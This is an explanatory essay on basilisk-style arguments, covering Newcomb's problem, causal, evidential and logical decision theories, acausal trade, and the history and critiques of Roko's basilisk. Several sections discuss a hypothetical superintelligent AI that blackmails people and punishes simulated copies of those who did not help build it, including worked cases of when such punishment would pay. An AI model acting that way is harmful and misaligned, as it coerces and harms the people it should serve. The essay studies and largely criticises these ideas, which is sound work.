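# Basilisk-style arguments: how spreading an idea could change what later agents do

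## What a basilisk-style argument is, and the decision theory it needs

A basilisk-style argument is an argument that spreading a certain idea changes how later agents behave, or what they have reason to do, usually in a way that harms someone who heard it. The later agent may be a person, a society or an artificial intelligence. In the best-known example, Roko's basilisk, a future AI punishes people who knew that it might exist and did not help to create it. A user of the online forum LessWrong put this example forward in 2010. A case without an AI is easier to follow.

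Suppose a leaflet goes round a town under a failing government, warning that an opposition movement, once in power, will seize the house of everyone who read the leaflet and gave the movement no money. Nobody in the movement wrote it. Some readers are frightened into giving money, which brings the movement nearer to power. Once in office, its ministers may notice that the fear of confiscation helped them get there. Townspeople become possible targets only by reading the leaflet. By the time the ministers could seize any houses, the money has long been spent, so it is a separate question whether they have any reason to do it.

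The general form has five premises:

1. A later agent can adopt a policy towards hearers, meaning the people or other agents who meet the idea before the later agent acts. It might, for instance, punish those who heard and did not help.
2. Hearers can foresee this policy.
3. Foreseeing it changes what they do, in a direction that suits the later agent.
4. Because hearers respond in this way, the later agent has a reason to adopt the policy.
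5. Spreading the idea creates more hearers.

If all five premises hold, anyone who passes the idea on gives the later agent more reason to carry out its policy and increases the number of people the policy can hurt. Frightening ideas do sometimes change what people do, and publicity does create hearers. The premises about foresight and the later agent's reason are more doubtful. Hearers must respond to the policy the later agent will actually have, not just to their fears about it, and the later agent must gain from a policy whose benefits all lie in the agent's past.

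All of this describes *influence through hearers*, where the later agent acts differently because earlier people can foresee its policy and respond to it. In *influence on readers*, the later agent acts differently because it has itself met the idea. For example, a minister might find the leaflet in an archive after the revolution, like the idea of confiscation, and start doing it. This requires no foresight on anyone's part and no theory of rational punishment. Each kind of influence can occur without the other. The minister could still find the leaflet if the whole town had laughed at it, and the frightened readers would already have paid even if someone had burned every copy on the eve of the revolution. Evidence for one kind is therefore poor evidence for the other. If an agent imitates what it has read, that doesn't show that punishing the past is rational, and an agent might imitate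 what it has read even if such punishment were proved irrational.

### The word "basilisk" and information hazards

The basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. The British writer David Langford brought it into science fiction with "BLIT", a short story published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. In the story, a terrorist stencils walls with an image called the Parrot, which kills anyone who sees it properly, so he wears goggles that distort his sight. Langford recalled in Ansible's *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, a column on his own website, that he had started from Douglas Hofstadter's account of Gödel's theorem, in which a kind of logical Trojan horse crashes a system of mathematical proof. He imagined a picture that would do the same to the brain's pattern recognition. "BLIT" uses the word "basilisk" only in the security marking on an invented official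 document. A sequel written as a newsgroup's questions and answers, Ansible's *comp.basilisk FAQ*, explains the link to the reptile.

Lethal information is an old theme in fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* lists an 1889 Ambrose Bierce tale about a story that kills its readers, and Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969), in which a transmission destroys any mind clever enough to understand it. In such fiction the information itself does the damage, whereas a basilisk-style argument needs somebody else to do it later. The broad modern usage covers both, as in the article on Roko's basilisk at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, which defines a basilisk as any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it.

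The more general term is *information hazard*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm "or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition is deliberately restricted to true information. If a basilisk-style argument is unsound, its claim that hearers are in danger is false, so spreading that claim is not an information hazard under this definition, even if it frightens many people. Many writers now use the term loosely for any harmful idea, true or not.

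Two entries in Bostrom's catalogue come close to the basilisk pattern. A *commitment hazard* is the risk that learning something will weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. His example is blackmail, where a target cannot give in to a threat she does not know about. A *knowing-too-much hazard* is the risk that having certain information will make a person a target. When Stalin's second wife killed herself in 1932, officials said she had died of appendicitis, and people who knew the truth were in grave danger. A basilisk-style argument combines these hazards, since learning of the threat both opens the hearer to pressure and makes the hearer a target.

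### Neighbouring ideas

Dangerous technical information differs from a basilisk-style argument because it gives somebody the ability to do harm. Examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which Bostrom calls a data hazard, and the bare idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb, which he calls an idea hazard. Both can lead to harm for people who have never heard of them. A basilisk-style argument supposedly gives a later agent a motive to punish people, but it gives no one a new ability.

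A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people believe it. In Bostrom's example, people who think their society has little corruption behave more honestly, and so keep corruption low. No later agent has to find the prophecy useful or work out who heard it. Influence on readers can be a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind, as when the minister reads that his movement will seize houses and then seizes them. Influence through hearers takes an extra step, because belief in the threat must first change how the hearers act, and that change must then give the later agent a reason to act.

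In his wager, Blaise Pascal argued that someone unsure whether God exists should live as though he does, since the possible loss is finite and the possible gain infinite. Someone who complies with a basilisk-style threat to avoid a small chance of terrible punishment reasons in much the same way. But Pascal did not suppose that publishing the wager would change God's policy. In a basilisk-style argument, the punisher's policy exists because people can think about it, and the later agent would have nothing to gain from the policy if no one had ever considered it.

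Basilisk-style arguments most closely resemble ordinary deterrence. A state that threatens retaliation also hopes that others will foresee its policy and change their behaviour. As Bostrom remarks, the purpose of a threat is to deter beforehand, not to take revenge afterwards, and carrying it out often leaves the threatener worse off. To make their threats credible, states build a reputation or leave something to chance, for example by starting a skirmish that might escalate. These methods require the threatener to be present while the victim is still deciding. The later agent in a basilisk-style argument arrives too late to send a warning or stake its reputation, because the people who heard the argument have already acted. If it punished old offenders to frighten its living subjects, that would be ordinary deterrence again. Otherwise, it has a reason to punish only if its choice can somehow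 count in favour of an outcome that is already settled. Decision theorists have argued about that possibility for more than half a century.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle at the centre of that argument, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted one-boxing, and she left before the choice is made.

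*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the world. One-boxing is very good news, since it makes it 99% likely that B is full:

- B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box. *Causal decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act with the best causal effects, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in B. If *p* is the probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000, because the predictor usually foresees this choice and leaves B empty.

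A much less reliable predictor is enough. Suppose that she is right with probability *q* whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then has the higher evidential value when *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or when *q* is above 0.5005, barely better than chance. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general rule that reliability must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. The threshold rises as the prizes get closer in value. If the small prize were worth half the large one, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

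### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Now let the second player be an exact psychological copy of the first, in a separate room, with no communication between them. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Original cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | original $0, copy $1,001,000 |
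| **Original defects** | original $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

A causal agent reasons that her choice doesn't affect the copy's and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each. An evidential agent cooperates, because her cooperation is strong evidence that the copy is cooperating too.

Lewis showed that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Each can take a sure thousand, and each receives a million only if the other declines his thousand. The other prisoner stands in for the predictor. Lewis observed that the best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch, and that this can happen before, during or after his own choice. A basilisk-style argument relies on this freedom about timing,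 with the hearer's mental picture of the later agent serving as a very rough replica made in advance.

*Logical decision theories* also recommend cooperating with the copy, but for a different reason. They include timeless decision theory, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, updateless decision theory, proposed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, and functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent following one of these theories chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, and it makes no sense to imagine the answer changing on only one of them. Likewise, the original cannot sensibly imagine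 defecting while her copy, running the same reasoning, cooperates. Either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, or both defect and get $1,000 each, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a mental model of the chooser, so the chooser takes one box for the same reason.

Evidential and logical theories agree on the cases so far, but they disagree on a third, the smoking lesion problem. In it, an imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the smoker, while avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent in the standard version of the theory doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A causal agent smokes, and so does a logical agent, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and does not depend on what she decides.

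| | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |

Causal theorists reject the charge that their advice is bad because it leaves people poor. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxers think they are choosing between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers think they have no choice about the million because it is either already there or not. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, so missing out on the million doesn't show that two-boxers are irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair, for example if a predictor pays only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they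 decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, had made this point against Lewis long before. He imagined a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which a double on the far side does whatever he does. If Leslie kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies too. He does not cause the second death, but he can ensure it, a relation he called "quasi-causation". He argued that it is as good as causation for getting things done. Someone who had watched a replica mimic every wave and grimace for hours would be foolish to press the button for a thousand minutes of freedom because the replica might press the other button this time.

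Leslie's replica example is persuasive because the match is nearly perfect. A causal theorist can accept every fact in it and still deny that guaranteeing an outcome without causing it is a reason to act. That disagreement remains open, and a basilisk-style argument that works through the people who hear it has to assume that one side is right.

### Acausal trade and acausal threats

Cooperation with a copy is the simplest case of *acausal trade*, in which agents who predict each other but cannot communicate both benefit. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* stresses that such agents have no reputation to protect, cannot retaliate, and have no court to appeal to, so each cooperates only because the other can predict whether it will. The article adds that the parties must be clever enough to predict each other, and close enough in power that the weaker can do something the stronger values. Oesterheld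 (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends the idea by proposing that people give weight to the values of similar reasoners elsewhere in the universe, because doing so makes it more likely that those reasoners do the same for them.

An *acausal threat* applies the same reasoning to extortion. It works only because the victim predicts the threatener, with no causal contact between them. The Alignment Forum article gives the example of an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob, who will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows this before he exists. If she is also sure that he will exist, she seems forced to pay. Unlike the two sides in the trade with a copy, who both gain, Alice ends up worse off than if neither agent had thought of the other,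 because she either loses the money or is punished.

Bob's position is roughly that of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, with Alice as the predictor. Her payment corresponds to the million, which has already been handed over or withheld. The resources Bob would use to punish her for not paying correspond to the thousand he could keep. The likeness is imperfect, because a one-boxer gives up the thousand every time, while a threatener whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. Still, the three theories divide over Bob as they do in Newcomb's problem, except for evidential decision theory. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will not waste resources on a settled matter, and Alice, who can see this in his code, ignores him. If he follows evidential decision theory, he would take only the opaque box, but he has no reason to punish Alice once he knows whether she paid, because punishing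 her cannot be good or bad news about a payment he has already checked. Only a Bob who follows a logical decision theory can treat his present choice and Alice's past prediction of it as one thing, and so have a reason to punish. The Alignment Forum article warns that this is not enough by itself, because a theory that permits cooperation with a copy does not automatically leave its followers open to blackmail.

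*Precommitment* means binding oneself now to a later act, even if carrying it out will then leave one worse off. It doesn't let a causal Bob influence Alice, because by the time he exists to bind himself, she has already either paid or not paid. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing, but only if she could do so before the predictor predicted her choice.

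### The simulation argument

Some basilisk-style arguments also use the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. It concerns *ancestor simulations*, detailed computer simulations of people in their makers' past, and it assumes that a simulated person could be conscious. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to acquire the necessary computing power, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations each of them runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the real history did, simulated people make up a fraction *fN*/(*fN* + 1) of the total. If *f* is one in a hundred and *N* is a million, that fraction is 99.99%. Bostrom concluded, without claiming to know which, that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our stage reach that level of technology, almost none of those that reach it run many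 ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Anyone who takes the last alternative seriously faces *self-locating uncertainty*, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable beings one is. A person could have this doubt even if they knew every objective fact about the world. If a laboratory makes nine simulated copies of a sleeping woman, and all ten wake in identical-looking rooms, each can know exactly what the laboratory did without knowing whether she is the original. The natural estimate for each is a 90% chance of being a copy.

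Uncertainty about whether one is a simulation can change even what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor works by running a single simulation of the chooser. She cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the original, and she cares only about the money that the original takes home. If she is the simulation, her choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, leaving the thousand dollars costs $500 on average and gains $500,000, so a causal agent takes one box.

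## Roko's basilisk: the argument of 2010 and the problem of rival future agents

Roko posted the original argument on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He had described the burden the day before, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. He argued that markets pay people for doing what strangers value, but that charity has no similar rewards. Someone who gives away most of her income harms a few people close to her, who punish her for it, and slightly helps billions of others, who ignore her. He mentioned an important figure in the movement to reduce existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), whose partner wanted that person to do less of this work for the sake of the relationship.

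Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small charity that hoped to see a safe superintelligent AI built before a dangerous one. In his second post, he looked for a way to relieve donors of the burden and warned that some might face a much worse one. Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong, deleted the post within hours. Extracts survive in the Alignment Forum article and in *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written wiki that is scornful of LessWrong.

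### The argument step by step

Roko began by supposing a good outcome, in which machine intelligence grows explosively and produces a single benevolent AI with no rivals, which he called a singleton. It acts on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical procedure that would let an AI pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. A commenter on Roko's earlier post outlined the plan in three steps: work out the goals implicit in how people actually decide, work out what those goals would become if people could reflect on them ideally, and give the result to an AI that can improve itself. For example, if villagers voted for a dam without knowing that it would flood their houses, the AI would go by how they would have voted had they known. Yudkowsky has called the proposal obsolete as of 2004, but people around the Institute were still discussing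 it as a live plan in 2010.

The next premise is that delaying the creation of a benevolent superintelligence does great harm. More than 150,000 people die every day, and wars and hunger continue, all of which such an AI could supposedly prevent. At that rate, a year's delay means about 55 million deaths. The AI would therefore prefer that people had created it sooner and had done more to avert any catastrophe that might have stopped them from creating it.

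Roko inferred from this that the AI "may have precommitted to punish" potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Donors who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. Because their giving would be over by the time the AI existed, he added that the AI would have to be an "acausal decision-maker", one that follows something like timeless decision theory. It might punish simulated copies of the donors.

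In this argument, the AI's benevolence is its motive for the threat. If the threat got the AI built one day sooner, and the AI then tormented a thousand donors who had held back, a crude count would be 150,000 lives saved and a thousand people harmed. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but thought it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

The last step of the argument is that some people are in more danger than others. People who had ignored existential risk would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", because a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't know about it. Life might be hell for many of those who had been trying to help, "say, the least generous half". Those who had thought about the punishment itself were the most exposed, because they had a better chance of modelling the AI in their heads and so of responding to its policy. Roko warned that anyone who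 gave more out of fear would make the AI even more likely to want to punish them. Some commenters complained that he had put them at risk just by letting them read this. RationalWiki compares the argument to the view of some Christian and Islamic writers that people who die without hearing of the true religion may be saved, while those who heard and rejected it go to hell.

All of this is influence through hearers, since the AI itself need never have read Roko's post.

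Roko then proposed that donors could keep their side of the bargain by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch. Donors would therefore have kept the bargain without giving up everything else. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure".

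The trick looks weak even if the rest of the argument holds. Suppose a one-dollar ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $5 million, and the donor would give away the winnings. The average donation across the branches is then fifty cents. An AI that threatens people to get their whole disposable income has no reason to accept that instead.

### An objection to the AI, not an appeal to build it

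Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, although many later accounts have him urging people to appease it or help create it. Under the post, a commenter named Gerard wrote that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates than to bring in more money. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and proposed replacing coherent extrapolated volition with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work or donate to reduce existential risk.

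Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, traces the mistake to a confusion about conditional statements. Roko argued that *if* people build this AI, it will punish those who gave too little. Someone who assumes the AI is coming may conclude that she had better donate, but Roko found the punishment intolerable and concluded that people must not build the AI. Bensinger quotes the websites Outer Places and Business Insider attributing the first conclusion to Roko, and adds that those who call the basilisk a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it to raise funds. The mistake is understandable, since Roko's post discussed giving more out of fear and proposed a way of satisfying the AI, but he was criticizing the Institute's plans rather than trying to extort money for it.

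Yudkowsky thought the criticism failed too. Torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that acted on an idealised version of those values would use neither. He later said there was about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it, and that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different one.

Who is right depends on what people would want after ideal reflection, which nobody knows how to compute. In Roko's favour, most people accept punishment as a deterrent. But they also expect the law to warn people first and to punish them only for breaking a recognised duty. Few would approve of tormenting a woman for keeping half her income when she had given the other half to a good cause. An AI that did approve would probably be adding up lives in a crude utilitarian way. Roko's warning is much more convincing against such an AI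 than against the one he was criticising.

Gerard's remark also points to a problem with the argument itself. A basilisk-style argument works only if hearers respond in a way that helps the later agent, but Roko, one of the first hearers, wanted to stop the AI from being built. If most people reacted as he did, the threat would delay the AI, and an AI that wanted to exist sooner would be better off without the threat.

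### The odds of this particular AI

Nothing so far shows that the AI in the argument is the one that will exist. Roko gave a rough figure in December 2010, when he wrote that he wished he had never learned of ideas that could do him so much harm, even after multiplying the harm by a small probability. He added that the probability was not very small: "More like 1/500 type numbers here". He did not derive the figure, which seems to cover the whole chain of events that ends in punishment, although a commenter on *Let me introduce Orphan's Basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, took it for the chance that the AI would be created.

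The usual sceptical response is to multiply conditions. RationalWiki lists about a dozen, of which these six carry most of the weight:

- a human being can model a superintelligence well enough to foresee its policy
- this particular AI comes into existence
- it can reconstruct a close copy of the hearer
- it has no better use for the resources
- it adopts timeless decision theory, which was still unfinished in 2010
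- the hearer has reason to care what happens to the copy

If the six were independent and each had a probability of 35%, the chance of all of them would be about 1 in 540, close to Roko's figure. At 10% each, it would be one in a million. The science fiction writer Charles Stross also questioned whether people alive now would be responsible for the delay, since they would have only a remote part in creating an AI that developed by repeatedly improving a simpler program. He compared blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not having the foresight to avoid having children.

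Multiplying probabilities in this way is a useful corrective, because each added detail makes a story more vivid and seemingly more plausible but can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. The method is easy to misuse, however. Almost any event looks improbable if it is divided into enough steps, and some of these conditions make others more likely. The probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. An AI that could reconstruct long-dead donors from scraps of evidence would have enormous computing power, so it would probably also have resources to spare. If each of those two conditions had a probability of 10% on its own, but the second rose to 80% once the first was true, the probability of both would be 8%, not the 1% found by multiplying 10% by 10%.

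A low probability doesn't settle the matter. When someone in the original discussion said that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, Roko answered that 10<sup>50</sup> future lives were at stake, enough to outweigh a probability that small. He was talking about what the AI stood to gain, but a frightened hearer can reason the same way about her own potential losses.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

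Pascal's wager, in its best-known form, gives salvation infinite value, so it makes no difference how unlikely God is, as long as he is possible. If *p* is the probability that God exists, and *f* is the finite value of having wagered on God when he does not exist, then wagering has an expected value of

*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞

for any *p* greater than zero. Refusing to wager has only a finite expected value.

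The *many gods* objection is that Pascal considered only one god. If other gods offer infinite rewards on different terms, his calculation supports each of them equally well. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* credits the objection to the eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection is decisive.

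Only some imaginable gods would weaken Pascal's wager, and Alan Hájek sets out the requirements in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* (2022). A rival god must offer an infinite reward, since otherwise Pascal's God is the better bet. This seems to rule out the Hindu goddess Kali and the Norse god Odin. The rival's terms must also be incompatible with those of Pascal's God, because if every god accepted anyone who believed in some god, a single wager would satisfy them all. Some defenders of Pascal reply that choosing any god is at least better than choosing none. Hájek counters with Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

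In 2020 Roko compared his argument with Pascal's wager and said that the many gods objection refuted both. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler had already examined how the argument drew on older religious ones. She treats the expectation of a superintelligent being with a will of its own as a form of implicit religion, which is a religious commitment among people who do not regard themselves as religious.

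The argument resembles Pascal's wager, but the AI's punishment is apparently finite, though very large. Probabilities therefore matter again, and a rival AI's milder threat can outweigh the first AI's if the rival is more likely to exist.

A closer comparison is Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom rewrote as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice its value the next day. Pascal thinks this unlikely. The mugger answers that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 2,000 times the money would be a good bet. Pascal objects that such a large payment is even less likely, but the mugger can always name a larger one. In the end he promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Something has gone wrong, since the mugger could come back every day with the same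 offer.

One proposed solution is to limit how good or bad any outcome can count as being. Another is to make the probability that a promise will be kept fall at least as fast as the size of the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that this is justified because people are rarely in a position to affect vast numbers of others. Yudkowsky objected that someone would then have to disbelieve that she was in such a position even given seemingly overwhelming evidence.

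Either solution would also limit the force of a basilisk-style threat, but such a threat is already weaker than the mugger's. The mugger has at least made an offer, which might be slight evidence that he can fulfill it, whereas no future AI has told Roko's readers anything. They have to imagine both the AI and its threat, and they could just as easily imagine a different AI.

### When rival threats cancel

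Yudkowsky argued in the original discussion that one could suppose an opposing AI just as reasonably as Roko had supposed his. A commenter on the "Orphan's Basilisk" post made the same argument about Steve, the imaginary AI in that post. The commenter said that an "Anti-Steve", who rewards people for eternity for knowing about the idea, is equally probable, so "the absurdities cancel out". The commenter added that leaving Anti-Steve out of the post gives Steve undue prominence in the reader's mind.

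Rivals to Roko's AI are easy to imagine. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer named AM hates humanity for creating it, kills almost everyone and torments the last five people. It would have been wiser not to help build AM. A less melodramatic rival is an AI made by a competing group, which punishes people for having funded the wrong project. This AI and Roko's might even share values but disagree about what had helped. One might want donors to have sped up the work, while the other might think that haste had nearly caused a disaster and punish the people the first would have spared.

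Suppose a hearer is deciding whether to give her disposable income to the project. Giving would reduce her well-being by 100 units, and punishment would reduce it by 1,000,000. She thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the later agent will be an AI that punishes people who did not help. On that assumption alone, she should give, because the expected loss is 2,000 units if she refuses and only 100 if she gives.

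She then remembers that the later agent might instead punish those who did help, and she judges this equally likely, at 1 chance in 500. If she gives, her expected loss from this punishment is 2,000 units, on top of the 100 she gives away.

| Chance that the later agent punishes helpers | Expected cost of giving | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
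| 1 in 500 | 2,100 | 2,000 |

When the two are equally likely, the threats cancel and only the cost of giving is left, so she should keep her money. Making the punishment worse would change nothing, as long as it became worse on both sides. In general, if *p* is the probability of an AI that punishes non-helpers, *q* the probability of one that punishes helpers, *H* the harm and *c* the cost of giving, she should give only if

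(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c*.

In the middle row of the table, the second AI is half as likely as the first, and she should still give. With these numbers, the second AI must be at least 95% as likely as the first before refusing becomes the better choice. If the punishment were a thousand times worse, it would have to be at least 99.995% as likely. The larger the punishment, the closer the two probabilities must be, so pointing out that rivals are possible is not enough to justify refusing.

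### What would break the tie

A sceptic can answer that nobody has any reason to think one of these AIs more likely than the other, but that doesn't give us a reason to think they are equally likely. Someone who has never seen two horses race should not be confident that their chances of winning are the same to within a hundredth of one per cent.

She may still be right to bet as though the two AIs were equally probable. She is almost sure that their probabilities differ, but if she thinks either one is equally likely to be the more probable, and by similar amounts, her best estimate of the difference is zero. Her decision depends on whether she has evidence that shifts this estimate.

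Something similar holds for someone who cannot settle on exact probabilities. Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails for a person whose probability for God is a range that includes zero, and Rinard has replied that the range for any contingent matter must lie entirely above zero. That reply does not help here, because the hearer's decision depends on the difference between two probabilities, which may well be zero or negative even when both are above zero.

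Some evidence would make one AI's punishment more likely than the other's. This would happen if the only organisation close to building a superintelligence announced that its system would punish people who had refused to support it, and published code that confirmed this. It would be like finding the confiscation of houses in the opposition movement's own manifesto, after seeing it only in an anonymous leaflet. A proof that one sort of AI gains by punishing and the other does not would also count. General evidence that AI developers dislike torture would make both AIs less likely, so it would not favour either, but it would reduce the harm the hearer should expect whatever she does.

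Defenders of the basilisk can argue that the two threats do not cancel out. If hearers respond to threats at all, an AI that punishes non-helpers should come into existence more often than one that punishes its own helpers, because the first threat encourages people to create the AI and the second discourages them. Suppose that each AI starts with a 1 in 500 chance of existing, and that the threats raise the first probability by a tenth and lower the second by a tenth. Refusing then carries an expected loss of 2,200 units and giving an expected loss of 1,900, so the hearer should give after all.

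This asymmetry is real, and the "Anti-Steve" reply does not address it. Its size depends on how many hearers give in and on whether fear makes more people help the AI than oppose it. Roko's own reaction suggests that fear could make more people oppose it.

The asymmetry also doesn't count against rivals from competing projects. An AI that punishes people for funding someone else encourages its own creation as effectively as Roko's does. Because Roko's AI demands all of a donor's disposable income, she cannot satisfy two such AIs. If her 1 chance in 500 were divided equally among forty possible projects, each of which would punish anyone who hadn't given it everything, then giving to one of them would reduce her expected loss from punishment by 50 units, less than the 100 units she would lose by giving.

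The asymmetry argument also relies on the assumption that an AI that would benefit from being feared will punish people, even though any help produced by that fear would come before the AI existed.

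## Would the later agent have a reason to carry out the punishment?

Suppose that an AI of the kind Roko described now exists, and that some people who had heard the argument did not help to create it. Tormenting them would take computing power that the AI could use for its own goals, and it would not make the AI's creation happen any earlier. Commenters on LessWrong made this objection in 2010, and it is still the simplest one.

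The objection is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory, because punishing would then only use up resources. The AI might see that being feared is useful and rewrite itself as an agent that always carries out its threats. But *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post that defends the threat, reports the commenter Tailcalled's argument that such an AI would care only about influencing its own future, so it would punish people who defied it after the rewriting and leave Roko's readers alone. The post answers that the AI might want to exist in as many possible universes as it can, and that a policy of punishing could serve this aim because the same reasoning goes on in all of them. An AI that accepts this answer is no longer following causal decision theory.

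The objection may not apply under logical decision theories, because they do not treat past help as fixed when the AI compares policies. Yudkowsky granted this in 2014, writing that if one models blackmail the same way as the prisoner's dilemma, most challenges to mutual defection also challenge the claim that punishing is pointless.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this reasoning. An agent using functional decision theory must suppose that her decision procedure gives an output it does not give, which means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz asks why she should not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses differently. He calls the theory's recommendations "insane" in cases such as blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Even if he is right, an AI might still follow such a theory, so his objection alone does not refute the basilisk argument.

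### Alice and Bob

The objection looks weakest in the case of Alice, who has read Bob's source code and is sure he will exist. Suppose she could leave him $1,000,000, and punishing her would cost him $10,000. If his code has him punish her for leaving nothing, she leaves him the money, and he never has to spend the $10,000.

If one line of the code were changed so that Bob left Alice alone whatever she did, Alice would read that line too and keep her money. Bob would then end up with nothing, instead of the million dollars he gets if he would punish her. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, that difference gives him a reason to be an agent who would punish.

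The hard moment for Bob comes if he finds no money. Perhaps Alice overlooked the line about punishment. Updateless decision theory has Bob follow the policy that was best before he learned what she did. If one Alice in ten would overlook the line, punishing is worth

0.9 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $899,000

on average, while never punishing is worth nothing. So Bob punishes her, although in the case in front of him this is a pure loss.

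This works only if Alice gives in to threats, which she might refuse to do. She must also be able to read the code that Bob will actually run, whereas Roko's readers had no access to the later agent's code.

### Single threats and policies of threatening

Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence had already asked whether a rational agent could carry out a threat that had failed to deter. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) compares threats with assurances. In his example, a farmer who is about to retire to Florida wants his neighbour's help with the harvest, and sincerely assures him that he will help in return. Once the neighbour has helped, returning the help would take effort and gain the farmer nothing. Gauthier thinks keeping the assurance is still rational, because the farmer ends up better off than if he had never given it.

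The farmer might instead threaten to stop maintaining the lane he shares with his neighbour unless the neighbour keeps doing his part. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out his threat, the farmer has no usable lane and is worse off than if he had said nothing. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single failed threat is irrational. He says this argument undercuts the defence of deterrence he gave in earlier papers.

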